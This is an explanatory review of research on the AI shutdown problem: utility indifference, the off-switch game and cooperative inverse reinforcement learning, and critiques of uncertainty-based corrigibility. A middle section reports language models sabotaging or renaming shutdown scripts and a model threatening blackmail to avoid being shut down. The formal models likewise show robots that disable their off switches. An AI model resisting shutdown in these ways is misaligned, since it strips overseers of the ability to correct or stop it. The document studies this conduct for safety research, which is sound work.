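### Indifference for agents that maximise reward

Meanwhile, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) adapted Armstrong's earlier method to agents that receive rewards over many steps and can't see the full state of the world. The paper also separated three aims that earlier papers had mixed together: making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event, making the agent act as if some event could never happen, and switching the agent from one reward function to another without it preparing for the switch or resisting it.

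Their example is a robot at a concert. At the entrance it decides who gets a wristband for people over 18, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It loses 1 point each time it asks to see someone's ID. A person checks its wristband decisions at random 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 point if the check finds a mistake. At the bar it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. The robot can expect about 0.5 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

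Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's actions can change its probability. The wristband is riggable, and so is any shutdown button that the agent can protect, block or persuade someone to press. Most of their methods replace the riggable event with an unriggable one.

One alternative is to base the reward on what would have happened if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. In the bar example, the reward could depend on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, and it serves only the guests it believes are old enough. But this doesn't work for a shutdown button, because people want the robot to respond to their actual press, not to whether they would have pressed the button under the default policy.

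A causal version uses rare events that the agent can't influence. In the example, the bar reward counts only for guests whose ID a person has checked at random. The robot can't tell in advance which guests will be checked, so it has to treat everyone correctly. This closely resembles the hidden die in the causal repair of utility indifference.

To make an agent act as if an unriggable event Z were impossible, the designer pays it a constant c whenever Z happens. The expected reward is then

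c · P(Z) + P(not Z) · (expected reward if Z doesn't happen)

The agent can't change P(Z), so only the last factor affects its choices. It behaves as if it were certain Z won't happen, although its beliefs remain accurate.

The method closest to the 2015 correction handles a change of reward function from R to R′. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a single extra payment:

C = (best expected future reward under R) − (expected future reward under R′)

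Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for R until the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. If the concert robot switches from its door reward to its bar reward in this way, the compensating reward cancels any gain from extra wristbands, so the robot hands them out honestly.

This correction fixes the problem of the coin and the mechanical arm. The 2015 correction depended only on the agent's first action, so an agent that built the arm was rewarded as though the coin always landed heads. The new correction depends on everything the agent has observed by the time of the change. The proof covers a change at a set time, but the same calculation works for a button. If the arm presses the button after tails, the best the agent could still have expected under R is 0, so it receives 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, the same as watching.

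The compensatory reward doesn't fix the problem with successors. The agent still acts optimally for R until the change, so if leaving out the feature that makes the construction machines halt saves any effort, it will leave it out. The causal version does better on this problem, as the earlier causal repair did, but Armstrong and O'Rourke don't address that repair's main fault, which is the incentive to interfere with the people who might use the button.

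The compensatory reward also gives the agent no reason to protect the arrangement, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under R′, so that the agent keeps a small stake in what happens after the change. In the construction example, even one millionth of U_S's disaster of −1,000,000 is a loss of 1, far more than the 0.01 the agent saves by skipping the feature. But this stake also gives the agent a slight preference about whether the change happens, which the compensatory reward was meant to remove.

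The paper ends with the hope that further research will go beyond indifference and achieve corrigibility, in which the agent actively helps people improve its rewards. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) later extended the indifference approach by editing the model the agent uses to plan. It points out that a designer can always produce indifference by deleting all the agent's goals, so the difficulty is keeping the agent useful.

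### Language models and shutdown instructions

The best-known recent experiments use language models, which read and write text and can operate a computer by issuing commands. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave several of them a series of simple maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown if one came. After the third problem, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

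*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a larger version that Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later ran with thirteen models. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further questions after it should have shut down. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

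The interpretability team at DeepMind, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, thought there was a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar set-up, in which the model has to submit its answers at the end, so that an early shutdown prevents it from finishing. The team counted a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Looking at the files first, or trying to save its answers, counted as a failure. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and, in some conditions, o3 and o4-mini 500 times each:

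| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% | Not reported |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% | Not reported |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% | 100% |

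The second row still includes some apparent sabotage, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing the permission to run it. But whenever Gemini failed to comply in that condition, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that this points to a risk of accidents more than to models pursuing their own aims. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. In Google DeepMind's set-up, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the team's own, which suggests that wording explains at least part of the difference between the two groups' results.

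A commenter on the post objected that this explanation misses why the behaviour matters. The commenter argued that the models reason just as Omohundro described, working out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and then give more weight to an explicit instruction when they have one. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow, task-specific form of that reasoning and provide no evidence that training has given the models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

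The two explanations are harder to tell apart than they seem. The threat of replacement changed nothing in the fourth row of the table, which is good evidence against a strong desire to survive. But both ambiguity and Omohundro's argument predict the result in the last row. As LeCun said of the coffee robot, a machine that has finished its job has no reason to protect itself. The clearest evidence for ambiguity is that adding one sentence about priorities could eliminate the resistance. But that sentence also ranks the shutdown above the task, which would change the behaviour even of a planner that had understood its original instructions.

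*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that no model in Palisade's study would have caused significant harm by continuing, that the study covers one kind of task, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. It also describes a test Anthropic published in 2025, in which its Claude 4 model read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. That response is harder to explain as confusion about a maths exercise, although the situation was just as artificial. Fortune (2026) reports University of California research on "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern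 for others, which would be a different cause from trying to finish a task.

### Whether these tests measure safe interruptibility

None of these experiments tests safe interruptibility as Orseau and Armstrong defined it, which concerns whether interruptions during learning change what an agent learns. The language models had finished training before the tests began, and nobody compared models trained with and without interruptions. A model that renames a shutdown script may never have learned anything from an interruption. It can predict the consequences of a shutdown from a sentence in its instructions, a case that Yudkowsky said the 2016 method couldn't handle.

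The shutdown mechanism also differs. In the 2016 model, the override is part of the agent, and the agent's actions can't affect it. Palisade's script is a file that the model can open and edit, and the shutdown happens only if the model requests the next problem. The tests are therefore closer to the 2015 requirements that an agent obey the shutdown button and not prevent anyone from pressing it. But they measure behaviour under particular wordings, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist under any wording.

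Researchers have also used DeepMind's old gridworlds with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text and gives the model only the grid, its own identity and the available actions, with no mention of goals or safety. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications*, the agent knows how the board works but has to learn from experience what is dangerous. It is supposed to learn not to touch the button, whereas Rainbow left it alone because it had learned nothing from being interrupted.

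The 2016 question still applies to language model training. Much of the reinforcement learning used there relies on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as A2C does. Leike and colleagues list these among the methods that aren't safely interruptible unless they are modified. If operators stop a model in training whenever it does something alarming, and it loses reward each time, it could learn to avoid whatever makes them stop it, including being noticed. To test for this, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how they behave once the interruptions end.

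## The off-switch game: allowing shutdown because the objective is uncertain

Orseau and Armstrong designed their agents so that an interruption would not change their estimates of which actions are worth taking. The Berkeley group wanted a robot to learn from being interrupted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has its own incentive to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what a person wants and treats her decision to switch it off as evidence about this.

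In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell said that the paper had two origins. The group wanted to translate some ideas from the 2015 corrigibility paper into its own framework. Meanwhile, Russell was talking to AI researchers about existential risk, and the ability to turn a system off kept coming up. In the slides for Hadfield-Menell's June 2016 talk, a fictional sceptic named "Sarah" gives the usual reply, that people can just switch off a system that becomes a problem. The paper was partly meant to convince researchers like her that a robot with a task has an incentive to keep running. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it didn't really convince them, mostly because they had moved on to other concerns.

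### An agent that is both corrigible and functional

According to the talk's abstract, in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016), an agent should be both corrigible and "functional", meaning able to perform non-trivial tasks. Corrigibility alone would be easy to achieve, since a machine that immediately switches itself off never resists anyone, but such a machine is useless "except perhaps as a novelty item".

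The slides use a simple model to explain why the two properties conflict. A robot can do its task and leave its off switch alone, disable the switch and then do the task, or shut itself down. If the switch still works, a person presses it with a fixed probability p. The robot's reward is R_task for completing the task and R_off for being off, whoever turned it off. Its options are then worth:

Disable the switch: R_task
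Shut itself down: R_off
Leave the switch alone: p · R_off + (1 − p) · R_task

The robot is corrigible if leaving the switch alone is worth at least as much as disabling it, and functional if leaving it alone is worth at least as much as shutting itself down. But the value of leaving it alone is a weighted average of the other two values, so it can't be higher than both. Suppose p is 0.3 and the task is worth 10. If being off is worth 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 7, so the robot disables it. If being off is worth 20, leaving the switch alone is worth 13, so the robot shuts itself down. Unless p is 0 or 1, both conditions hold only when the two rewards are equal. Soares and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with a fixed reward for shutting down.

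Hadfield-Menell traced the conflict to the designer's uncertainty. A designer installs an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want to turn the robot off, but a fixed reward function forces her to decide in advance which outcome the robot should prefer. He considered penalising the robot for shutting itself down, but objected that the designer would have to list every bad action beforehand. He also considered making the robot believe that it would be shut down exactly when it should be. He argued that the switch would be unnecessary if this belief were true, and that the robot would have a wrong model of the world if it were false. The remaining option, indifference, gave the robot no reason to preserve the switch. He concluded that the robot has to value being off differently depending on whether the person turned it off.

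### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The group already had a framework in which a person's actions could change what a robot considers valuable. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function behind their behaviour. The paper identifies two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goals. A robot that watches a person fetch coffee and adopts her reward function will want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that she acts as though nobody were watching, but if she knows a robot is learning from her, she might explain the coffee machine to it or show it where she keeps the spare beans.

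Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a game for two players, a person and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other has chosen. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the current state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The robot always aims to maximise this reward, but its estimate of what that requires changes. Because the players share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

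In one example from the CIRL paper, a person makes paperclips and staples, and then a robot works alone. A number θ from 0 to 1 measures how much she prefers one to the other. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.49 she gives up a little immediate reward, but the robot learns that she has no strong preference and does better afterwards. In a simulated test with a robot moving around a grid, demonstrations chosen partly to inform the robot also led to better behaviour than demonstrations that only pursued reward, across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences.

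Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players can play optimally using only the current state, the person's knowledge of θ and the robot's current probabilities for θ. They don't need the game's history, because θ is the only information they don't share. This makes optimal strategies much easier to compute than in most games with hidden information, although large problems are still hard.

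In the slides' first model, the person is part of the robot's surroundings, and her pressing the switch is a chance event with some probability. In CIRL, she chooses her actions based on what she wants, so the robot can learn something about θ from a press.

### The moves and the payoffs

The off-switch game is a small CIRL game with a single unknown, the value U to the person of an action that the robot is considering. Shutdown counts as 0, so a positive U means that the action is better for her than having the robot off. She can't write down her utility function correctly, but she can respond to a specific proposal. The robot has a probability for each possible value of U and makes the first move:

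- **Act.** It carries out the action immediately, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
- **Defer.** It tells the person what it would like to do and waits. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0. If she lets it go ahead, it does what it proposed and the payoff is U.

Filan raised the point that it may seem odd for the robot to decide whether a person gets to use the switch. Hadfield-Menell answered that a model of the incentive to accept oversight has to include a way of avoiding oversight.

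Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The same quantity is the smaller of two differences:

Gain over acting: E[−U · (1 − π(U))]
Gain over switching itself off: E[U · π(U)]

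Deferring is better than acting when the person stops harmful actions, and better than switching off when she allows useful ones. The first advantage corresponds to the slides' condition for a corrigible robot, and the second to their condition for a functional one. If Δ is positive, the robot would rather defer than bypass the person or shut itself down, which was impossible in the model where the off switch had a fixed chance of being pressed.

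In the abstracts of the preprint and the 2017 conference version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the word "functional" with a remark in brackets that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off. Neither abstract uses the word "corrigible".

### Why a rational person is worth deferring to

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth

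0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−20) = 4

If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20:

0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 0 = 8

The incentive Δ is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot prefers to ask even though it believes that its plan is probably good and that it will probably get to carry it out.

Theorem 1 generalises this to any beliefs about U, provided that the person is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring then leads to the action when U is positive and to shutdown when U is negative, which is the better result in each case. Since deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be, it can't be worse on average, and Δ is at least 0. If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is positive, because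 deferring is better than switching off when U is positive and better than acting when U is negative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this result to draw a comparison with the theorem about free information. If the robot could find out whether U is positive before choosing, it would act if U was positive and switch itself off if it wasn't, earning 8 in the example. Deferring to a rational person earns the same, because she makes the choice the robot would have made with her information.

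Ordinary information never hurts on average because the decision-maker can ignore it if it is unreliable. But a robot that defers in the off-switch game lets the person decide, so it can't ignore her answer. Theorem 1 therefore requires the person to be rational, even though the theorem about information also holds for unreliable signals.

The robot must also be able to keep learning about its rewards. In the standard model of sequential decisions, an agent that is unsure of its rewards can replace each one with its average and behave the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds only if the agent can't learn more about them. If a designer replaced the two possible values in the example with their average, 4, the robot would no longer think the person might have a good reason to stop it. Its incentive to defer would fall from 4 to 0, and any chance that she might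 wrongly stop it would make the incentive negative.

### When the robot is certain

If the robot is completely certain of U, the averages drop out of the formula and Δ is the smaller of −U · (1 − π(U)) and U · π(U). For a positive U the first expression is at most 0 and the second is at least 0. For a negative U it is the other way round. So:

Δ = −U · (1 − π(U)), if U is at least 0
Δ = U · π(U), if U is negative

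The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases. If a robot is certain its action is worth 10 and the person wrongly stops it one time in twenty, deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so Δ should be −0.5. The printed formula gives 9.5, which would mean that a robot certain of its objective never has a reason to bypass the person. That contradicts the result the formula is supposed to prove.

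That result holds once the cases are corrected. A robot that is certain of U can't gain by deferring to the person, and it loses by deferring unless the person is sure to choose correctly. If the person might choose wrongly, the robot disables the switch when it thinks the action is good and shuts itself down when it thinks the action is bad. The abstract in MIRI's post contains the same conclusion, that a robot with no uncertainty about human preferences will be incorrigible or non-functional "if the human is even slightly suboptimal".

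A robot that knew a person's utility function exactly might still need an off switch, a possibility discussed in a footnote to the paper. The person could know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and so recognise that the robot's plan would be disastrous. In the game, such a robot would still be uncertain about U. The formula for Δ doesn't distinguish between not knowing what the person wants and not knowing what the action will cause, so either kind of ignorance gives the robot a reason to defer to someone better informed.

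### People who make mistakes

Now suppose that the person in the earlier example makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

(1 − q) · 8 + q · (−4) = 8 − 12q

The 8 comes from the good actions she allows and the −4 from the bad ones. Acting is still worth 4, so deferring is best only when q is below one third. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 2 and the robot would bypass her.

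The error rate that the robot will tolerate falls quickly as it becomes more confident. This table keeps the two possible values, +10 and −20, and changes only the probability that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational person | Δ with a rational person | Deferring is best if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
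| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | No error rate |

A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will therefore bypass a person who is right 97% of the time. Its only goal in the game is to maximise her utility, and it expects bypassing her to do that.

People usually make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" person, who lets the action go ahead with probability

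π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how unreliable she is. When β is 0 she is fully rational, and as it grows without limit her choice approaches a coin toss. With β at 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time but wrongly allows one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 7 in the original example, so Δ is about 3. The robot would keep deferring until β reached about 19.

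The slides also consider a person who is consistent but has "the wrong estimate of her preferences". She allows an action only if its value is above some threshold other than 0. With a threshold of 5, she would still make the right choice in both cases of the example. With a threshold of 15, she would stop the action every time, which would give the robot no information about U. Deferring would then be worth nothing, and the robot would bypass her.

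### Theorem 2: uncertainty against the cost of being overruled

Theorem 2 combines these effects in a single formula. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her rises.

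The proof rests on a property of the normal distribution. For any reasonably smooth function f,

E[U · f(U)] = μ · E[f(U)] + σ² · E[f′(U)]

Putting π in place of f gives the value of deferring:

μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]

The robot's best alternative is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting μ in the positive case leaves −μ · (1 − E[π(U)]) plus the term with σ². The bracketed expression is the probability that she stops the action, which is Pr(C). In the negative case there is nothing to subtract, and μ · E[π(U)] is already −|μ| · Pr(C). A sentence in the published proof again swaps the two cases, but the final formula is right.

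The term |μ| · Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose by deferring if the switch were a random event unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike. The other term is the benefit it gets because the person's choice depends on U. The robot defers if that benefit is larger than the loss. If the person is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, the slope averages to 0 and there is no benefit, however uncertain the robot is.

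In the example with +10 and −20, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation happens to be 12. A robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, facing a rational person, has

Δ ≈ 4.53 − 4 · 0.37 ≈ 3.05

If the standard deviation falls to 6, Δ drops to about 0.9. If the standard deviation stays at 12 but the person decides by coin toss, the benefit disappears and Δ is −4 · 0.5 = −2. This leads to the slides' conclusion that a robot must be more uncertain if it is to defer to people who make more mistakes.

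When Δ is negative, the robot follows its best guess, acting without consulting the person if μ is positive and switching itself off if μ is negative. If μ is exactly 0, it expects acting and switching off to be equally good, so deferring to her doesn't lower its expected payoff even if she chooses at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the formula with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's objective is clear and a toddler would struggle to understand a problem with its driving, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument concerns limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

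Few people would want the car to behave differently. But the 2015 requirements make no exception for operators who might misuse the button, whereas in the off-switch game, whether a robot accepts shutdown depends on how it rates the person's judgement. A robot that would not let a toddler switch it off would, by the same calculation, also resist a competent adult whose judgement it underrated.

### Too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful

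Since uncertainty increases the robot's incentive to defer, a designer might try to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this by adding a designer who programs the robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how customers' preferences vary. Each customer can give the robot an imperfect estimate of what the action is worth to them. The designer can program the robot to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are, so that it remains unsure.

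In the simulations, the robot generated the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain raised Δ, its incentive to allow shutdown, but beyond a certain point lowered the value of the game to the customer. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that knows nothing about a customer's preferences will readily ask permission, but it can't tell which action to propose.

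"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that a robot that is too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. It also predicts that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex. Adding uncertainty makes the robot less useful, so a designer who worries that its model of its customers is wrong can't simply add more to be safe.

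### How well the preprint describes the 2015 problem

In their preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the shutdown problem "essentially analogous" to a version of their game in which the person acts at random. In this version, the robot knows U, and the person lets the action go ahead with probability p, regardless of U. Deferring is worth p · U, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. If U is 10 and p is 0.7, the robot can expect 7 from deferring and 10 from acting. Deferring can be as good as the robot's best alternative only if p is 0 or 1, or if the action is worth exactly as much as being off. They liken this to the 2015 results on indifference.

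An important difference between the two approaches is that the 2015 agent never treats a button press as evidence about its utility function. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that the 2015 model contains no human agent from whom the machine could learn about utility. In his view, indifference is the solution if the agent already has all the information about utility that it will ever get.

The agent's first action in the 2015 model can change the chance of a button press, whereas the robot in the random version can only remove the person's choice or leave it alone.

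In the 2015 model, whether the button is pressed can also depend on how well things are going, as in the examples of the coin and the mechanical arm. If every press were random and unrelated to the value of the outcome, the agent would have no reason to manage the news.

Indifference in the random version is a coincidence that requires particular values of p or U, whereas the correction term f(a₁) in the 2015 paper produces it after every first action, whatever U_N is. According to the preprint, the 2015 robot is at best indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. But Soares and colleagues make their agent indifferent between the switch being pressed and not being pressed. The agent leaves the switch alone if disabling it would reduce U_N at all, and it doesn't shut itself down unprompted if that would also reduce U_N. They didn't prove that indifference was the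 best anyone could do. They thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

The random version is closer to the fixed reward for shutting down that Soares and colleagues tried first and rejected, though even in that proposal the agent could influence the chance of a press. The preprint's other description, "an alternative formulation of this problem", is more accurate because the Berkeley game changes what the robot knows about its goal and what it can learn from a press.

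### One decision and one source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as an abstraction, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, of more complicated situations that could involve many people and machines, long interactions, communication, deception and physical coercion. They leave several additions for later, such as a cost for disabling the switch, a second person, or a person who is unsure what the robot plans to do. Omitting the cost makes it easier for the robot to bypass a person than it would often be in practice, and omitting her uncertainty about the robot's plans makes her supervision more effective.

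The game also lasts only one round, so the robot can't become more certain over time, and the person can't act differently early on to teach it something useful for later. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that these dynamics were part of the reason he and Smitha Milli developed a later version with several rounds.

Within that single round, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. If it could learn about U another way, it would have less reason to defer. In the example with +10 and −20, a robot that learned the true value beforehand would act when it was 10 and switch itself off when it was −20. It would earn 8 on average without asking anyone, and its incentive to defer would fall from 4 to 0.

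Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that games of this kind were primarily an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself. He thought the available methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives weren't good enough for systems capable enough to pose such a risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open whether a robot would manipulate the person it learns from. They planned to study this next, and expected that the close link with the value of information would remove any incentive to mislead her about her own preferences. They didn't prove this, and their game can't test it. The person already knows U, and the robot describes its proposal truthfully and always does what it proposed, so it can't deceive her.

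## Whether uncertainty about the objective is enough for corrigibility

The off-switch theorem describes an ideal robot. The Berkeley argument needs four premises to apply the theorem to a real machine that people could switch off. The robot must aim only at the person's utility. Its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its model of her behaviour must be sound. Her choice between stopping it and letting it go ahead must carry information about what she wants. Finally, the robot must still be uncertain about her utility when she reaches for the switch.

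All four premises matter for the same reason, which follows from the formula for the incentive to defer. A robot that expects its plan to do good gains by deferring to a person only if seeing her press the switch would make the plan's expected value negative. The earlier action was worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the person chooses wrongly one time in ten, a press would lower the probability that the action is good from 80% to about 31%, and its expected value from 4 to about −11. Stopping would then be better by the robot's own estimate, so it has no reason to disable the switch. If one of the premises is false, a press may not make the expected value negative.

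### Giving a robot this aim

The off-switch game assumes a robot whose objective is already to satisfy the person's preferences, whatever they are. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten relayed an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell about whether anyone could build such a robot. Engineers train most modern systems by rewarding behaviour that comes closer to a target. Alexander sees no natural place in that process to insert an aim like "maximise this person's utility, which you don't know yet".

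Russell answered that this is a problem only for systems based on deep learning, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, still searches game trees in the old-fashioned way. Yudkowsky accepted that people can train systems to pursue clearly defined goals in artificial environments. But he pointed out that although a programmer can reward a system for producing certain webcam images, nobody knows how to make it care about the actual paperclips in front of the camera. A person's utility is even harder to specify as a goal than paperclips are.

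It is also unclear whether people have utility functions. Alexander had spent the day writing and deleting drafts of his article while cursing the keyboard, and a machine that inferred his preferences directly from his choices might conclude that he enjoys this. Designers therefore have to write a rule for interpreting behaviour, and "Corrigibility" (2015) had already objected that an agent would resist attempts to correct such a rule.

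Russell thought this objection understated the progress. He gave the analogy of finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is much better than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but they disagreed about how the machine would behave if the rule was wrong.

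### When the formula or the prior is wrong

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI funded, uses small games to examine whether uncertainty about the objective is enough for corrigibility. In the first, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human player knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. She tells the robot which option to take.

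Nine robots in ten have the correct formula. In the tenth, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about θ, as the Berkeley argument requires, but it prefers the risky option whatever θ is, so the human's orders can change its beliefs about θ without changing what it does. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

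Adding a shutdown button after the risky choice makes no difference, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on. Carey then considers a robot with hard-coded obedience, which shuts down on command whatever it believes. The person can now order the safe option first and a shutdown second. The sound robots earn 1 and the faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

The faulty robot still plans with the wrong formula, and it will take a route to its goal where the button doesn't work if there is one. A large reward for shutting down would stop it, but would make the sound robots shut down too, so nobody would gain anything. Exact utility indifference would leave the robot with no preference between shutting down and carrying on, so its choice would often be undefined. If it broke such ties by doing as it was told, it would defer wherever a shutdown was possible, which would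 defeat the purpose of making it autonomous. Across the games, the robots violate the first four of the five 2015 requirements.

These robots are unusually likely to disobey because they assign zero probability to a mistake in the formula. In the games, the robot also puts the person's error rate below 1%. By a rough calculation, a faulty robot that allowed even a 2% chance of a wrong sign would therefore obey an order to shut down. A defender of the Berkeley approach could conclude that designers only need to make the robot's uncertainty broad enough.

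Carey argues that uncertainty would be enough only if it covered everything that could matter, including the robot's prior, its discount rate and the way it sorts actions into types. Nobody can compute probabilities over all possible worlds and values, so designers will use approximations, which can contain errors that the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover. Carey also argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of critical errors.

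Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify its code rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the Berkeley framework, but doesn't provide a design. Verifying the module is probably easier than removing the incentive to bypass it, whatever mistakes the rest of the system contains. Removing that incentive is close to the original shutdown problem.

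### What a press tells the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had analysed human error by assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that neither assumption is necessary. Whatever the robot's beliefs look like, its choice depends on only five numbers:

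- p, the probability that the action is good;
- G, the average gain if it is good;
- L, the average loss if it is bad;
- g, the probability that the person allows a good action;
- b, the probability that she stops a bad one.

In this notation, deferring is worth

p · g · G − (1 − p) · (1 − b) · L

and it beats acting immediately when

(1 − p) · b · L > p · (1 − g) · G

In words, the harm she prevents must outweigh the good she blocks. (The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript in the formula for deferring, but the last line of its proof is right.)

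For a robot that is 99% sure its action is worth +10 and not −20, the condition becomes 0.2 · b > 9.9 · (1 − g). If the person is equally likely to err in both directions, this gives the same limit as before, an error rate of about 2%. But blocking good actions affects the robot's decision far more than missing bad ones. The robot bypasses a person who stops every bad action if she also blocks more than about 2% of the good ones, yet it defers to a person who never blocks a good action even if she misses 19 in 20 bad ones. A confident robot therefore bypasses a cautious supervisor while deferring to a careless one, which is the wrong behavior for an emergency switch that operators should press when in doubt.

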